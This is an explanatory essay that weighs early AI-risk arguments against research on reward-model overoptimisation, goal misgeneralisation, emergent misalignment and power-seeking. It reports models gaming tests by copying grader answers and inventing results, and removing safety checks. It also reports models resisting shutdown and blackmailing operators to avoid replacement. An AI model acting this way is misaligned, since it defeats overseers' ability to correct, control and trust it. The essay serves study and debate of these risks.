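final score = r − λ × log(p_new / p_old)

Here p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the tuned model and the original model give to the answer, and λ sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the original model. If the tuned model is 20 times as likely to write the answer as the original was, the logarithm is about 3. With λ at 0.1, the answer loses 0.3 points. Researchers use the average of this logarithm over the tuned model's answers, called the *KL divergence*, to measure how far tuning has moved a model.

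Hibbard's machines would have watched faces and listened to voices to judge whether people were happy. In RLHF, a rater compares two texts, so the procedure rewards answers that raters prefer, whether or not they make anybody happy. RLHF also usually penalizes a model for drifting from its starting point. Hibbard's plan had no such penalty, and neither did the machine in Yudkowsky's objection, which was free to remake the galaxy. Hibbard also warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number, which is all a reward model returns.

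Hibbard's 2001 recogniser was permanent. A reward model also stays fixed while the language model trains against it, but engineers can then collect new comparisons of the tuned model's answers and retrain the reward model. Repeating this brings RLHF closer to Hibbard's 2004 design, in which the recogniser kept learning. It also lets people mark down tricks that the previous reward model failed to penalise, if they notice them.

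### When something searches for high scores

Image classifiers provided the first clear evidence that a learned concept can fail under pressure. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make a good classifier mislabel a photograph by changing it so slightly that people saw no difference. A year later Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues published a simple recipe for these *adversarial examples*:

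altered picture = picture + ε × sign(gradient of the loss)

The gradient shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker would increase the network's error. The method changes every pixel by a tiny amount, ε, in the direction that increases the error. In the best-known example, a network classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

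In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues explained part of this. They trained networks on altered pictures whose labels looked wrong to people, and the networks still did fairly well on ordinary photographs. The networks had evidently used patterns that predict the right label but are invisible to people. A network's concept of a panda could therefore agree with ours on ordinary photographs while relying on different evidence, which is close to what Yudkowsky had warned about.

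People rarely come across adversarial photographs by chance, because someone has to search for them. Reinforcement learning routinely does a similar search, since it keeps whatever raises the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of this search when a reward model provides the score. They needed more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, then tuned language models to score well with a proxy while tracking the gold score.

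At first both scores rose. Then the gold score levelled off and fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

In best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the best-of-n gold score would peak at 1.25 when d was 2.5 and fall back to zero when d was 5. The chosen answers would then be no better than the untuned model's, although the proxy would score them much higher. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted those up to 60,000.

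Ordinary random error can't explain the fall in the true score. Suppose a proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, with variances of 4 and 1 respectively. Choosing answers with high proxy scores partly selects for luck, but the true score still rises, on average, by four-fifths as much as the proxy score. For the true score to fall, the proxy must have systematic errors on the unusual answers that the search finds.

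Yudkowsky wrote in 2006 that nobody could solve this kind of problem with computing power. When Gao and colleagues made the proxy larger while keeping the number of comparisons at 90,000, the gold score improved. The larger networks evidently gave more sensible results in cases the labels left open, as Hibbard would have expected. But the improvement was gradual, and the problem did not suddenly disappear at any size. They also found that a language model five times as large over-optimised about as much as the smaller one. That is mildly reassuring for anyone who expects a more capable machine to exploit its reward model harder, but they compared only two sizes.

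The deduction for drift worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the model drifted but did not raise the gold score for a given amount of drift, though Gao and colleagues thought this result might depend on their settings. Their gold model was itself a neural network, so a fall in its score need not mean that people would like the answers less. But OpenAI had already seen human ratings fall in this way in 2020, when researchers optimised a summarising model too hard against its reward model and got garbled summaries that people disliked.

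Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same reinforcement-learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true quality. The problem can therefore occur without a separate recogniser, the part of Hibbard's design that Yudkowsky attacked.

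More data helps, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues proved an upper limit on how much tuning can improve the true score:

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true scores, and p is the share of all possible answers relevant to a given question. When K is large, the limit depends on the logarithm of M. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles that logarithm, which raises the limit by only about 40%. Engineers who let a model drift further without collecting more comparisons gain nothing and may end up on the falling part of the curve.

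The proof assumes that judging one answer gives the system no information about answers outside the comparisons, much as the program could not infer the labels of the remaining six pictures from the ten it had. A curve of this shape still explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results when Aouad and colleagues trained real reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons, even though real reward models do generalise to new answers.

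### The right reward and the wrong goal

A system can also learn a bad goal from an accurate reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. The agent's only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level.

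The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles. Langosco and colleagues use *goal misgeneralisation* for cases like this, in which a system gets a low reward in new conditions but still acts capably, as if pursuing some other goal. To make "as if" precise, they test whether the system's path is better explained by pursuit of a goal or by a fixed set of moves. In a small grid world, their test gave a probability of 99.99% that an agent walking to its target's old position was pursuing a goal. For an agent that had memorised its route and got stuck when it started elsewhere, the probability was about 7%.

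To find out what the CoinRun agent was pursuing, the researchers let it pass through the wall at the end of the level. It went through and kept moving right in all 114 trials, so it had apparently learned to move right rather than to reach the wall. A second part of the system, the critic, estimated how much reward was still to come. Its estimates were highest beside the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. The two parts had learned different goals from the same accurate reward, and neither goal was the intended one.

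Another of their experiments is very close to Yudkowsky's argument about labelled smiles. They trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered, so the choice depended on the agent's own bias. If its designers had wanted lines, they would have had no warning from its performance in training.

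In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a repeat of the experiment in which the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and that agent went on to find coins everywhere. This is good evidence for Hibbard's side, because the designers only had to break the link between the coin and the far end of the level, without ever showing the agent a coin in the middle.

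But they knew which correlation to break, and an engineer training a chatbot may not know what its good behaviour happens to correlate with. The fix also worked less well in a maze where the agent was looking for cheese. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area.

### Cheating on coding tasks

Companies now train their best models partly by reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as repairing a program so that it passes a set of tests. Passing the tests is a proxy for a working program, and models sometimes pass them without repairing the program.

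*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from four companies on tasks, such as searching a log file, that could be solved honestly but also offered shortcuts. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a file of answers meant for the grader and copied them. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking script, worked out that it never opened one of the required files, and submitted an empty file along with invented results. In 72% of cheating episodes, the model wrote out a reason for the shortcut, often treating it as ordinary problem-solving.

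Cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's design and early training but learned mainly from examples afterwards, cheated 0.6% of the time. Thaman takes this as strong evidence that reinforcement learning is associated with more cheating, although the two models' later training also differed in other ways. Each model did 40 single tasks and 35 chains of tasks, so a model that scored 0% could still have a true rate of a few per cent. Closing off the shortcuts cut cheating by 88% without making the models less successful. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder ones.

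In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) removed the answers from the test environment. Nearly every frontier model tested still searched for them, first in the project's history, then in the stored data behind that history, then across the whole file system. These attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems. Gui thinks the models learned to do this in training environments that did leak the answers. If so, they resemble the agent that ran past the coin, because behavior that was rewarded in training persists where it gains them nothing.

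Developers have seen the same thing in their own training runs. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes reward hacking in early experiments. In one case, the model was supposed to fix a bug in a piece of software but instead installed a later version and read the code there. The developers added training data about such behaviour. They also had a separate agent attack their training environments and closed the gaps it found, repeating this until it found no more. A later model may still find tricks that the attacking agent missed.

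In *Countdown-Code*, a study of small number puzzles, models learned to cheat when as little as 1% of their supervised training examples showed cheating. Reinforcement learning then made the cheating more common and spread it to other kinds of task. How far it spreads seems to depend on the model. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit group EleutherAI, trained models on some exploits and tested them on others. Qwen models used the new exploits more often only when the prompt asked them to hack, while OpenAI's open models did so whether or not it did.

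### When narrow training changes everything else

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced it at OpenAI and extended it to other subjects. They generated 6,000 requests for advice in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and used GPT-4o to write correct and incorrect answers. A copy of the model trained on incorrect advice about cars suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Copies trained on correct answers showed no such change, so the incorrect advice caused the misalignment, not the extra training itself.

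Wang and colleagues then examined the model's internal activity and found a pattern that was strongest when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding this pattern to the original model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies made them behave better. They suggested that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character, good and bad, from its training text. In their account, training the model on bad advice strengthens its imitation of a bad character because that is an easy way to produce the advice, and the model then imitates the character's other habits too.

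Later work mostly fits this explanation. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), blocking a small set of such patterns throughout the training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to an untouched model raised it to as high as 45.4%. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before the training to partly predict how well it would answer particular questions afterward.

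In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) still describe the cause as contested. They trained eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect. Twelve of the datasets had a matching set of good answers to the same prompts, and models trained on the good answers showed almost none of the effect. But two models with the same overall rate could misbehave in quite different ways, and the rates in earlier work had depended heavily on the questions, the judge and the cut-off. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

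Nobody in the early debate predicted anything like this. Yudkowsky feared that a machine would extend a concept in a direction no human would think of. These models seem to generalize much as a person might, from one kind of bad conduct to bad conduct in general. To do that, a model must have something like a concept of bad character, and presumably of good character too. Hibbard might have found this somewhat reassuring, since models could generalize from good conduct in the same way.

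Reward hacking can have similar effects. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that models which had learned to cheat in its coding environments went on to misbehave elsewhere. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to reproduce this in Llama-3.3-70B, a model anyone can download. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and the prompt hinted at ways to cheat. By the end of training, the runs that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time. Their average score on ten measures of misbehaviour also rose, including one of whether the model would use blackmail to stop a monitoring system. Runs that never learned to cheat showed no such rise.

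In some runs, Jose and Stastny added a statement to the training prompt that hacking was acceptable in this case. The models cheated just as much, but their scores on the other measures stayed close to those of models that had never cheated. A few words of context changed what the models learned from the same reward. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute found no benefit from such prompts in the models they tested, so it is too early to rely on them.

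Next they tried to give a model the same idea beforehand, by training it on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as useful to developers. The model then gave answers that favoured hacking and defended it when challenged. But after learning to cheat, it behaved worse than models trained without the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across their five runs (higher is worse). A model's stated values can therefore be a poor guide to how later training will change it. However, this experiment used one model in one environment, and the documents were a very small addition to its original training data.

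Wang and colleagues found a milder effect in a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that had learned to cheat about 80% of the time. Both this model and a comparison model that almost never cheated scored 0% on their main test of misalignment. But the cheating model more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have, and removed safety checks that got in the way of its task more often than the comparison model did.

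### The case that training mostly works

Most of these researchers were looking for failures, and the systems in which they found them usually do what their designers want. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of an RLHF-trained model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many. Nearly all of the training examples were in English, yet the tuned models also followed instructions in other languages. The examples did not determine how the models would behave in those cases, but the models mostly behaved as their designers would have wanted.

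Good behaviour can also generalise from a few examples. Wang and colleagues took the model that had become misaligned after learning to write insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code. Its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, although it had nothing to do with code. They warned that other kinds of misalignment might be harder to reverse.

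In 2023 Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, replied to a podcast interview in which Yudkowsky had predicted that AI would kill everyone. Pope rejected Yudkowsky's comparison of training with evolution. He argued that evolution built the brain's reward system and its ways of learning, but that people acquire their particular desires during their lives, from what that system rewards. People come to love ice cream, for example, by eating it and enjoying it. On this view, engineers should avoid rewarding a machine for behavior they don't want. Pope also thought that practical training methods could reach only a small part of the enormous range of possible minds that Yudkowsky often described.

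Pope's comparison with a single lifetime fits a language model better, because training adjusts the model itself rather than the plan for building it. But the agent in CoinRun also learned within one "lifetime", was rewarded only for coins, and still learned to run to the right. Engineers can withhold a reward for bad behaviour only if they or their tests detect it, and the models that copied answers show that they often don't.

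In 2024 Pope and Nora Belrose, then at EleutherAI, criticized *counting arguments*. In the version they chose, training will probably produce a schemer, meaning a model that behaves well in training to gain power later, because far more of the possible goals would lead to scheming than to sincere helpfulness. They replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot learn anything. For example, a network trained on 60,000 labelled handwritten digits could label 10,000 new ones in 10^10,000 ways, nearly all of which get only about a tenth of the digits right. Yet even quite simple networks get more than 98% right, because training doesn't pick at random among the possibilities.

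Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic who had used a counting argument himself, replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. He argued that they should have counted the settings of a network's weights. Many settings produce the same simple rule, and few produce any particular complicated one, so this kind of count correctly predicts that networks will generalise. Counting can therefore work in principle, but it doesn't yet support the conclusion, because nobody knows how to do the count for helpfulness and scheming in a large model. Belrose and Pope were right that we can learn very little from the sheer number of bad goals, and the same applies to Yudkowsky's huge number of possible classifications. We need experiments to find out whether training finds the intended goal.

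Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, made a different objection in a 2022 essay called "Reward is not the optimization target". In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, each update to a network looks like this:

change in weights = step size × reward × (direction that makes the action just taken more likely)

The reward determines how strongly the training procedure reinforces whatever the network just did. The network may never represent the reward, let alone pursue it. Hibbard and Yudkowsky wrote as though a machine rewarded for signs of happiness would try to maximise those signs. On Turner's account, it would learn whatever habits had tended to come before the reward, such as telling a joke when somebody is nearby. Such a machine would have no particular reason to look for the easiest way to produce a smile.

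This is a good criticism of how people argued in 2006, and the effect of adding a few words in the Llama experiments supports it. But it counts against Hibbard's hopes as much as Yudkowsky's fears, because if a reward does not automatically become a machine's goal, then rewarding a machine for human happiness does not automatically make it love people. The criticism is also less reassuring about models that know how their training works. A model that reads the grading script and writes whatever will score well is acting very much as if it wanted a high score, and training will reinforce that habit whenever it succeeds.

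### Judging Hibbard, Yudkowsky and the smiley faces

Hibbard claimed that a capable recogniser would not be fooled. He was right about tiny smiley faces, since current models that accept images can easily tell a drawing of a face from a photograph of a happy person. But the general claim has failed so far, because invisible changes to a photograph have fooled good classifiers, and language models have found answers that reward models overrate. Larger reward models do better, so he was right about the direction of progress. However, he was writing about recognisers better than any human, and nobody has trained one and tested it against a superintelligence.

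Yudkowsky claimed that a recogniser trained on examples would misclassify new cases. He was right that examples don't determine how to treat some cases, that a capable system may treat those cases in a way its designers didn't want, and that its behaviour in training may give no sign of this. The yellow gem experiment clearly demonstrates all three. He underestimated how often networks treat such cases sensibly, and how much it would help to use larger networks and more varied examples.

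The disputed premise was that a goal learned from examples diverges from the intended one in new conditions. Deep learning has shown that this *may* happen, in image classifiers, game-playing agents and language models, but has refuted the general rule that it *will*, since CoinRun agents trained with the coin in varied places did go for the coin. CoinRun also supports the newer version of the premise, about goals that form inside a trained system even when its reward is accurate, though that evidence comes from a very simple agent. None of this shows how often a much more capable system would go wrong, or how badly.

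The smiley-face example has held up worst. No trained system has done anything like filling its surroundings with smiley faces. In 2014 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune searched for images that would get the highest possible scores from an image classifier. They found static and abstract patterns, which the network labelled as familiar objects with over 99% confidence. What a machine mistakes for happiness may therefore look nothing like the smiley face a person would imagine. Some people who use such scenarios say they meant them only as outcomes nobody knew how to rule out, not as forecasts, and on that reading the example was fair. But it encouraged readers to look for a machine too stupid to recognise a face, whereas the models that cheat today often do so because they can predict exactly how their work will be checked.

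## Do the arguments about power-seeking and sudden self-improvement hold?

The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal but did no harm, because it could only run and jump. To explain how a wrong goal could lead to disaster, the early writers also claimed that a capable agent with almost any goal would seek power, and that capability might rise too suddenly for anyone to correct the goal. Omohundro gave the standard argument for power-seeking in 2008, and Hanson and Yudkowsky debated how quickly capability would rise in the last weeks of that year.

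### From a chess robot to a search for power

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, wanted to show that a machine with a harmless goal can still do harm. His example was a robot that plays chess. He gave a ten-minute version of the argument at the AGI conference that March, and later approved a transcript, which he posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). It goes roughly like this:

1. An intelligent system takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. The goal could be anything, and the system could be a neural network or a hand-written program.
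2. A powerful enough system can change its own software and hardware. An improvement pays off for the rest of its existence, so it has a strong reason to improve itself.
3. A careless change could alter its goals, so it will study itself and state its goals clearly before making any changes.
4. To avoid wasting resources through inconsistent choices, it will come to act as if it were maximising a utility function.
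5. It will then protect that function, keep itself running and gather resources, because all three help it score well.

Most of the dispute is about step 4. Omohundro based it on the expected utility theorem, an economics result that goes back to John von Neumann's work in the 1940s. According to the theorem, an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if it were maximising the average score of some utility function. An agent that breaks the conditions can lose resources for nothing. Omohundro imagined someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. She would drive in circles, wasting time and energy without ending up better off by her own standards. Competitors can exploit such weaknesses in people and animals, but this creates pressure to fix only the weaknesses they have found. A machine that inspects its own design, he argued,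 would look for all of its weaknesses and remove those that were easy to fix.

The robot would resist its owner even without any fear of death, because it can expect to play more games by resisting. Suppose it expects to play 1,000 more games when she reaches for the switch, and that trying to block her has a 90% chance of success but means playing five fewer games. The robot can then expect 0.9 × 1,000 − 5 = 895 games if it tries to block her, and none if it lets her switch it off.

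If its designers subtract 2,000 for blocking the owner, blocking her is worth −1,105 and the robot lets her go ahead. So designers can counteract the tendency, as Omohundro always acknowledged. But he expected simple fixes to fail against a clever machine. For example, a robot built to dislike changing its own code might write a separate program to do the work instead.

Bostrom kept the conclusion in 2012 but relied less on consistency. He listed five things that help with most goals: surviving, keeping the same final goals, thinking better, having better technology and having more resources. He also pointed out that an agent who never meets a clever bookmaker loses little by holding inconsistent beliefs, and saves the effort of making them consistent. On his account, an agent needs only a goal about the future and enough skill to see what would help achieve it.

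Bostrom's most alarming case also depends on a superintelligence having no serious rivals and being able to build self-copying spacecraft with few resources. Such an agent might gather resources almost without limit. Even if it wanted just 32 paperclips, it could use the surplus to check repeatedly that it had made 32. An agent that lacked this technology, or had equally powerful rivals, might find expansion a waste of effort.

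*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) later dropped the theorem and argued that if your goal is to play good chess, you should try to stay on, because you can't play once somebody turns you off. This version is harder to dispute, but it assumes that the machine has a goal.

### Whether language models have goals in this sense

Omohundro thought his argument covered neural networks. This is less obvious for language models, because they learn mainly by predicting text written by people who wanted very different things. Later training teaches a model to write as a helpful assistant, but it can usually still write as another character, such as a pirate, if a user asks. A goal that appears in one conversation may belong to the character and be absent from the next conversation.

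The theorem doesn't support the argument about power-seeking. In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher then at Berkeley, argued that any behaviour maximises some utility function, for instance one that scores 1 for exactly what the system did and 0 for everything else. By that standard, even a machine that twitches at random maximises a utility function. The argument about power-seeking applies only to a system that ranks outcomes in a stable way and acts to bring about the ones it ranks highly.

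Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for stable rankings in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer, swapping the order of the options. They then gave every event x an average utility μₓ and a spread σₓ, chosen to fit this formula as well as possible:

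P(model picks x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the standard bell-curve function that turns a distance into a probability. If x's average is 1 higher than y's and both spreads are 1, the model should pick x about 76% of the time.

If a model chose at random between the options in every pair, a quarter of all triples would form a loop like the one between Memphis, New York and Chicago. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. Larger models also rated a gamble close to the average of its possible outcomes, and rated a situation more highly if it was likely to lead to a good one. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

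The results on power were mixed. Larger models mostly gave lower ratings to outcomes in which an AI gained power by force, though a few capable models did not. Models of every size gave moderately favourable ratings to other kinds of power. Larger models were also more opposed to futures in which their own preferences had flipped, which fits Omohundro's prediction that a system will protect its goals. Mazeika and colleagues noted that this does not show that current models actively resist such changes.

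These are stated preferences, and a model that chooses "A" over "B" may not act on that choice. Averaging over the two orders can also hide inconsistency, because a model that always picks the option listed first will look indifferent. And a model might give a consistent ranking because it has learned how a fairly consistent person would answer. The study is good evidence that models don't answer such questions at random, but weaker evidence that they pursue any goals.

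Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how models go wrong instead. The group, from Anthropic, its fellowship programme and elsewhere, split each model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A steady archer and an erratic one both aim at the number 10 on a scale. The steady archer hits 13 every time, so her bias is 3 and her variance is 0. The erratic one hits 7 and 13 equally often, so her bias is 0 and her variance is 9. Both have a mean squared error of 9. Hägele and colleagues call the share of this error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. It is 0% for the steady archer and 100% for the erratic one. A machine that consistently pursued a wrong goal would resemble the steady archer.

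The researchers usually gave a model each question or task at least 30 times. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, and the models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the more erratic its mistakes became. Even among repeated attempts at the same question, mistakes were more erratic in the longer attempts, although these were about as accurate as the shorter ones. Model size had less consistent effects. Larger Qwen3 models made less erratic mistakes on easy questions and, less clearly, more erratic ones on the hardest.

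Hägele and colleagues concluded in the "Hot Mess" paper that future failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on LessWrong, disputes that conclusion. It argues that, by the paper's measure, a superb machine would be almost wholly incoherent if its few tiny errors were random, while a rock would be perfectly coherent. It also notes that in one family of models, error-incoherence fell as the models got larger on four of the five groups of questions. A reply from the paper's side accepted that "coherence" was a confusing name for consistency between repeated attempts, and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence. The abstract quoted in the post has "incoherence" where a revised version has "error-incoherence", so anyone quoting the paper should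 check which version they have. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that some of the results also fit an explanation unrelated to the models.

The choice of tasks matters more for the argument about power. Hägele and colleagues needed tasks with known right answers, and they believed that training had not rewarded the wrong thing on these tasks. They expect that when training does reward the wrong thing, consistent errors could come to dominate as models improve. Their results therefore can't show how a model with a badly chosen reward would behave.

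The two studies are compatible, since a person can have stable preferences and still make erratic mistakes on a long task. Together they show that models are more consistent than an imitator of millions of people might be, and much less reliable than the agent in Omohundro's step 4. But an agent doesn't have to be perfectly consistent to notice that it can't finish a task if somebody switches it off.

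### Tests in which models resisted their operators

In 2025 Anthropic put models in charge of email at fictional companies. Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, quotes Anthropic's description of an early version of the test, which used Claude Opus 4. Emails implied that the company would soon replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic then tested 16 models from several developers. VentureBeat reports blackmail rates between 65% and 96% for leading models when their goals conflicted with the fictional company's and they also faced replacement.

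Some models resorted to blackmail when the only pressure was the threat of replacement, and explicit instructions against harmful behaviour did not fully prevent it. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints passages in which Anthropic attributed this to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion.

The researchers had put the embarrassing emails in plain view and left the model few other options, so it may have been continuing a familiar thriller plot. To look into this, Anthropic sorted Claude Opus 4's runs by what the model wrote about its situation. The model used blackmail in about 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. The artificial setting may therefore have made blackmail less common than it would have been in a convincing one. But what a model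 writes about its situation may not be what drives its behaviour, and the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways.

Palisade Research, a non-profit, ran a simpler test. Its researchers gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down before they had finished. In May 2025 they reported that OpenAI's o3 had prevented the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, despite being told to allow it. They later found that models resisted more often when told they would never run again. They thought a "survival behavior" could explain some of the resistance, according to Jordan News' *Study Reveals Some AI Models Resist Shutdown*.

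Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* gives a more mundane explanation for one model's resistance to shutdown. The researchers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning in Palisade's test and found that the model was trying to finish the maths problems, which it took to be its main job. When the researchers stated clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared.

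This is bad evidence for a general wish to survive, but it fits Omohundro's argument quite well. Gemini resisted being switched off so that it could keep doing the maths, much as a chess-playing robot would resist so that it could keep playing chess. One commenter on the study distinguished two kinds of instrumental convergence: a narrow kind, in which a model protects its current task, and a general kind, in which training makes a model preserve itself whatever it is doing. DeepMind's results support only the narrow kind, and they show that a clear sentence was enough to counteract it in that model.

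Fortune (2026) describes a working paper from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz in which seven models had a task that would lead to the shutdown of another AI model. All seven acted to protect the other model, and the researchers saw deception and attempts to disable the shutdown. Omohundro's argument does not explain why a system would protect another model that is no use to its goal. The models may instead have learned loyalty to their own kind from human writing, where it is common. If so, a model could resist its operators without having reasoned that doing so would help it achieve any goal.

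Critics of Palisade's tests object that the tests are far from ordinary use. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, answered that companies generally don't want their models to behave like this "even in simulated scenarios". In 2025 Anthropic said it knew of no real case of the behaviour it had tested for, but that statement is now out of date. When Anthropic published further agent tests in 2026, it again called its results early warning signs rather than real incidents. But it also cited a real incident, in which an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an article attacking a volunteer programmer after he rejected its code.

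### What the philosophers doubt

The most basic objection is about what a machine's goal can cover. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the set of moves it searches. More computing power lets the program search more positions, but none of them contains a power switch. That is true of every chess program people use, and it is a fair objection to Omohundro's choice of example. The objection doesn't apply to a language model that can run commands on the computer that hosts it, because its possible actions include shutting down that computer or stopping someone else from doing so.

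In *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft he later published as "Instrumental Divergence", Gallow accepted the assumption of a rational agent and asked what would follow if its desires were chosen at random. He found that such an agent would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, keep its desires as they are, and leave more options open later. Suppose one door leads to a single room and another to a corridor with two rooms. If each of the three rooms is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the corridor is the better choice two times out of three.

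That tendency is real, but it falls far short of seizing power. Gallow found no similar tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concluded that his own results gave at most weak support to Bostrom's fear of catastrophe. A defender can reply that money, energy and computing power are what keep choices open in the real world. But Gallow's result shows that this claim needs evidence about the world, because it doesn't follow from rationality alone.

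David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this is enough to show that an agent would cause a catastrophe. The agent would have to seek so much power, and in such a way, that people permanently lost control. Money helps in almost every career, for example, yet few people rob banks to get it. The usual reply is that most people have scruples and a good chance of getting caught, while a much more capable machine might have neither. Thorstad thinks that people who make this reply need to argue for it, and that theorems about agents with random goals don't provide that argument. The disagreement then depends on what a machine would risk or lose by taking power, and so on how much more capable it was than everyone else.

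### Hanson and Yudkowsky on speed

Yudkowsky expected one project to get very far ahead. He thought a few deep insights into how intelligence works would matter most, and that a small team might find them. Once the team's machine could improve its own design, each improvement would help it find the next. He compared this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by piling up layers of uranium and graphite. The added layers had little visible effect until each neutron produced, on average, slightly more than one new neutron. After that the reaction grew by itself. He also pointed to human evolution. Our brains are only about three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and have much the same layout, but only humans have been to the Moon.

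Hanson estimated from economic history that the world economy doubled about every 900 years when most people farmed, and about every 15 years after industry spread. He thought that machine intelligence might cut this to a month or less, but he expected the growth to be spread across many firms that bought, sold and copied one another's work, as before. He thought that progress came mostly from accumulating many useful pieces of knowledge, and that no single insight would let one team outrun the rest of the world. He admired Cyc, a project whose staff had been writing down common-sense facts for a computer since 1984. He also thought that the first machines as capable as people would probably be detailed copies of human brains.

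| Question | Yudkowsky, 2008 | Hanson, 2008 | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| What drives progress? | A few deep insights | Many accumulated pieces of knowledge | Fairly simple methods with far more computing power and data |
| Who leads? | One project, far ahead | Many, sharing and trading | Several large companies, close together |
| What do the machines look like? | Designs that can rewrite themselves | Copied brains, or large stores of knowledge | Trained networks that nobody wrote by hand |

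Hanson was more accurate than Yudkowsky about the number of competitors. Companies have matched one another's advances within months, partly because researchers publish their methods and change employers. The small team in Yudkowsky's scenario also looks unlikely now, because only organisations with a great deal of money can keep up with the growth in computing power. Epoch has estimated that the computing power used for the largest training runs grew four- or fivefold a year from 2010 to 2024.

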